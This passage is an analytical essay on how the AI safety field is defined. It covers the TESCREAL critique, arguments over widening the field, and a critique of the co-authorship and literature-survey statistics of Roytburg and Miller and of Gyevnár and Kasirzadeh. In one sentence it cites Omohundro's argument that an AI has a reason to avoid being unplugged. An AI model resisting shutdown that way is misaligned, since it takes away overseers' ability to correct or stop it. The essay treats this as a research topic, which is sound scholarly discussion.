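Gebru and Torres argue that the values behind the attempt to build AGI grew out of the twentieth-century Anglo-American eugenics movement. They think the eugenicists' racism and ableism remain widespread among people trying to build AGI, and that these people use words like "safety" to evade accountability.

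Parts of this family tree are easy to confirm. Globaia, which has mapped the seven ideologies, dates the word "transhumanism" to 1957, the year the biologist Julian Huxley used it as the title of an essay. Huxley became president of Britain's Eugenics Society soon afterwards. In 1996 Nick Bostrom sent the extropians' mailing list the email for which he later apologised, and in 1998 he co-founded the World Transhumanist Association. His Oxford institute began with research on human enhancement. The Singularity Institute's founders were singularitarians who wanted to build a superintelligence as fast as they could.

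But where an idea came from doesn't determine whether it is true. Omohundro's argument that a chess machine has a reason to avoid being unplugged doesn't depend on what Huxley believed. The fear also has other sources. Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* quotes a 1960 essay in which Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, warned of the "dominance of the machine", long before extropianism existed. And Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh count the belief that AI safety researchers are all committed longtermists among the oversimplified stories that persist when the two sides avoid talking to each other.

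TESCREAL also isn't really a name for the camp. Gebru and Torres use it to explain the race to build AGI, and Globaia notes that many people who work on AI don't know how close they are to these ideologies. The label covers both the people building AGI and the MIRI staff who want governments to stop them. Gebru and Torres could reply that both groups expect a superintelligence to decide humanity's future, and that this belief makes the companies' product sound more important. Yet they conclude that researchers should work on defined tasks, for which people can develop safety protocols, instead of a machine meant to do everything. MIRI also wants to stop that machine, though for different reasons and perhaps not permanently. MIRI is therefore closer to Gebru and Torres than to Anthropic on whether anyone should be building AGI now.

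### Whether all work against harm should count

Other critics wanted to widen the field. Lazar and Nelson (2023), in *AI safety on whose terms?*, noted that big AI companies were reportedly investing in AI safety while cutting the "trust and safety" teams that dealt with harm from existing systems. They considered the field's technical agenda inadequate at a time when the British government was putting £100 million into its taskforce.

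Two years later, Harding and Kirk-Giannini made the philosophical case for widening it. They think researchers who accept the broad definition, which covers all work against harm from AI, often follow one of two narrower ideas in practice. One limits the field to catastrophes that future systems might cause. The Alignment Forum, for example, says it exists mainly because misaligned AI may be the greatest risk civilisation has faced. The other limits the field to the methods of safety engineering, such as listing the ways a system could fail and estimating how likely each is.

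Harding and Kirk-Giannini judge these definitions by whether they explain why typical AI safety projects belong together, and whether adopting them would reduce harm. They argue that the engineering definition leaves out Bostrom's theoretical work on machines' goals, which nobody would do with engineering tools. The catastrophe definition leaves out most experiments, because a technique for making current models reliable has no special connection with extinction. A language model produces hate speech and bomb-making instructions for the same reason, which is that its training data contained such things.

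Harding and Kirk-Giannini also worry about gatekeeping. Suppose two teams run similar experiments on a current model, and only one presents its results as a step towards controlling future systems. A funder who requires that framing will favour people who already believe in catastrophic risk, even though the experiments are equally good. Harding and Kirk-Giannini therefore want shared conferences, funders who don't ask applicants to mention catastrophe, and AI companies without separate "ethics" and "safety" teams.

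One objection is that catastrophes would then get less attention. Harding and Kirk-Giannini answer that work on catastrophes would lose only its automatic priority, and would still come first if it reduced harm more than the alternatives, though they suspect it does not.

The case for a narrower definition also begins with this answer, because nobody has an agreed scale for comparing a measured fall in biased hiring with a tiny change in the probability of extinction. The two projects would rank very differently under Bostrom's arithmetic than under David Thorstad's, so "merit" might come to mean whatever the judges already valued. A separate field lets people prepare for something that has not happened yet without competing against work on harms that can already be counted. It also need not take anything from AI ethics, just as cancer research doesn't stop anyone from studying heart disease.

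Harding and Kirk-Giannini's comparison is less convincing if other communities also work against harm from AI, since those communities can cover what a narrow AI safety field leaves out. Their argument about politics is stronger. When a government holds an "AI safety summit", the name affects whom it invites, and a minister may not know that the experts on hiring software use a different name for their field. A public body that limits itself to extinction risk without saying so does much more damage than a grant programme that does so openly.

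Even the broad definition would not include all of AI ethics. A rejected loan applicant may deserve an explanation that lets her challenge the decision, even if it doesn't improve the bank's software. Harding and Kirk-Giannini put much of the work on such explanations outside AI safety because it aims at justice rather than at reducing harm. They say the same of questions about who may legitimately hold power.

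### Who writes papers with whom

Dani Roytburg and Beck Miller tried to measure the distance between the AI safety and AI ethics research communities. For *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, they collected 102,329 papers from twelve conferences held between 2020 and 2025. They searched these for 114 safety terms and 102 ethics terms, then used a language model to discard papers mainly about something else. This left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors.

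Roytburg and Miller report that 83.1% of co-authorship links join people on the same side. If researchers had chosen co-authors at random, only about half the links would have stayed within a side. They also report that 5% of papers account for more than 85% of the connections between the sides. They call the result a schism.

A paper's score is its number of safety keywords divided by its total number of safety and ethics keywords, so a paper with two safety keywords and one ethics keyword scores 2/3. A paper counts as "pure" safety only if it scores 1, and as "pure" ethics only if it scores 0. Authors get a score from their papers in the same way. By this rule, 2,328 of the 4,564 authors with at least two papers (51%) are "mixed", meaning that they have used both vocabularies. This is hard to reconcile with a schism between the two fields.

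Roytburg and Miller describe the 83.1% as links between authors who work exclusively on one side. Under their own rule, that figure would have to be 100%, because a pure safety author and a pure ethics author can never have written a paper together. Their joint paper would have to contain neither ethics terms nor safety terms, so it would not be in the collection.

Their other figures suggest what happened. They report that 73.5% of safety authors' links, and 68.2% of ethics authors' links, stay on their own side. For every link between the sides, there are then 0.735 ÷ 0.265 = 2.77 links within safety and 0.682 ÷ 0.318 = 2.14 within ethics, and

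(2.77 + 2.14) ÷ (2.77 + 2.14 + 1) = 83.1%

The figures fit exactly if everyone counted is on one of two sides. Roytburg and Miller therefore probably assigned many mixed authors to one side or the other based on their keywords, although they do not describe doing so.

This method also inflates the result, because the keywords in a joint paper count towards both authors' scores. Suppose that two people write three papers each, including one together, and that a coin toss decides the subject of every paper. If their joint paper is about safety, each of them ends up on the safety side unless both of their other papers are about ethics, so the chance is 3/4. They land on the same side with probability

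(3/4)² + (1/4)² = 62.5%

although neither of them chose a partner by subject. Roytburg and Miller checked their figure against networks with shuffled labels and with rearranged links, but neither check corrects for this.

The finding about bridges is weaker still. The underlying figures are for authors, not papers. The best-connected 5% of authors lie on 88.1% of the shortest chains of co-authors between the two sides. When Roytburg and Miller labeled authors at random, the figure was still 86.4%, so a few people with many co-authors would lie on most of the shortest chains between almost any two groups in this network.

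The share of researcher pairs connected by five links or fewer is better evidence of a gap. It is 16.9% for pairs of one safety researcher and one ethics researcher, compared with 21.5% when the labels are assigned at random. But the share is even lower, at 15.0%, for pairs of ethics researchers, so part of the apparent gap may exist because ethics researchers are sparsely connected to one another.

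Roytburg and Miller's search terms and sources also affected which safety researchers they counted. Some of the terms, such as "corrigibility" and "shutdown problem", come from MIRI's circle, but others, including "out-of-distribution", "explainability" and even "testing", could come from almost any machine learning laboratory. "AI governance" is on the ethics list, so a paper from GovAI could count as ethics. They also left out preprints and forums, where much agent foundations work appears. Their "safety" side is therefore probably mostly accident research in machine learning, plus conference papers from the companies' alignment teams. The distance between LessWrong and FAccT may well be greater than any they measured.

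### From search terms to a list of laboratories

Bálint Gyevnár and Atoosa Kasirzadeh surveyed AI safety research twice and collected papers differently each time. For *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), they searched two databases of mainly peer-reviewed work for papers that combined a term for AI with a word beginning "safe", "robust" or "align". They added papers linked by citation to eleven influential ones, screened all 2,783, and kept 383. Each paper they kept had to state a clear need for safe AI as part of its motivation and be useful beyond one narrow application.

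The largest group of these papers dealt with noise and outliers, such as wrongly labelled examples in a program's training data. The smallest group included work on corrigibility and malevolent superintelligence. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh concluded that the literature does not support the usual association of AI safety with existential risk, and that the field continues older work on the safety of aircraft, medicines and computer networks.

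The search method contributed to this result. It used the term "robust", which is common in statistics and brought in many papers on noisy data, and it ended on 1 November 2023. The databases do not cover LessWrong or the Alignment Forum, where people worried about extinction publish, so the study would find few of them, as Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh partly acknowledge. They did establish that there is a great deal of peer-reviewed work on safe AI that does not depend on any argument about extinction.

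For their 2026 comparison of 3,550 papers, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh took the 1,770 ethics papers from two conferences, FAccT and the similar AIES. Safety had no peer-reviewed conference to itself, so they started with the earlier 383 papers and added 1,397 from 35 laboratories and other sources, and from individual researchers, whom they chose with the help of previous surveys. These additions make up 78% of the safety papers.

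Drawing up such a list largely means deciding who is in the camp. This one includes MIRI, the Future of Humanity Institute, GovAI, Redwood Research, METR, OpenAI and Anthropic, and less obvious choices such as Meta and RAND. It leaves out Apollo Research and Paul Christiano's Alignment Research Center. The choice affects the results. In the 2025 review the most common risk was noise and outliers, but in the larger collection it was system misspecification, which covers mistakes in design and testing. New research since 2023 may explain some of the change, but adding the publications of MIRI and Anthropic to a database search would change the results in any year.

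The comparison also uses different criteria for the two sides, usually selecting safety papers by the author's employer and the paper's subject, but ethics papers by conference alone. A FAccT paper by a student at Stuart Russell's Berkeley centre therefore goes into the ethics collection.

One of the two researchers then sorted every paper by the risks and remedies it discussed, using only the title and abstract. Ethics researchers often involved the people affected by a system in designing it, which safety researchers almost never did. Only safety researchers monitored models' written reasoning. Where both groups studied the same problem, such as how a model reaches its answers, they often had different reasons. Ethics researchers tended to want explanations in order to hold someone accountable after a failure, while safety researchers wanted to use them to prevent the failure.

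The wording of safety abstracts has also moved closer to that of the average ethics abstract. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh warn that this may not mean the ideas are converging, because more and more authors use AI tools that make their writing sound alike.

### Which findings survive a change of definition

The theorist who studies how to switch off a machine, the professor who builds delivery robots and the civil servant who tests models for dangerous abilities come out differently under each of these boundaries:

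| A person is in the camp if they... | Theorist | Robotics professor | Civil servant |
|---|---|---|---|
| take part in the forum and career network | In | Out | Partly in |
| hold TESCREAL beliefs | Probably in | Out | Out |
| work to reduce any harm from AI | In | In | In |
| work to prevent catastrophes | In | Out | In |
| publish peer-reviewed safety research | Sometimes | In | Probably out |
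| work for a laboratory on the 2026 list | Probably in | Probably out | Probably in |

Only the theorist belongs, or probably belongs, to the camp under nearly all of these definitions. By Stephen McAleese's count, groups in her speciality, agent foundations, account for no more than 3% of the field's technical workers. People can therefore agree that theorists like her belong to the camp and still disagree about most of the people they are trying to classify.

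One finding that still holds is that this centre exists. Ahmed and her colleagues described it using its forums and career advice, and many of the same organisations appear in records of grants and fellowships. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also arrived at it, because they found no dedicated conference to sample and had to name laboratories instead.

Much of the camp's technical work is about ordinary faults. Even with MIRI, METR and the Future of Humanity Institute on the list, the most common category in the 2026 collection concerned problems such as poor modelling choices, overfitting and bad benchmarks, rather than catastrophe. The categories only describe what the papers are about, and many authors may have chosen those subjects because they fear extinction.

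The overlap with AI ethics probably holds too, at least for the problem of understanding what a model is doing. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found it in their 2026 comparison. Roytburg and Miller collected their papers differently and still put "AI transparency" on one of their lists and "transparency" on the other.

The exact percentages are unreliable. The two communities may well write fewer papers together than their shared problems would suggest, but the 83.1% figure depends on how Roytburg and Miller labelled people who had worked on both sides. The share of AI safety research that concerns extinction depends just as heavily on whether the count covers journals, laboratories or forum posts.
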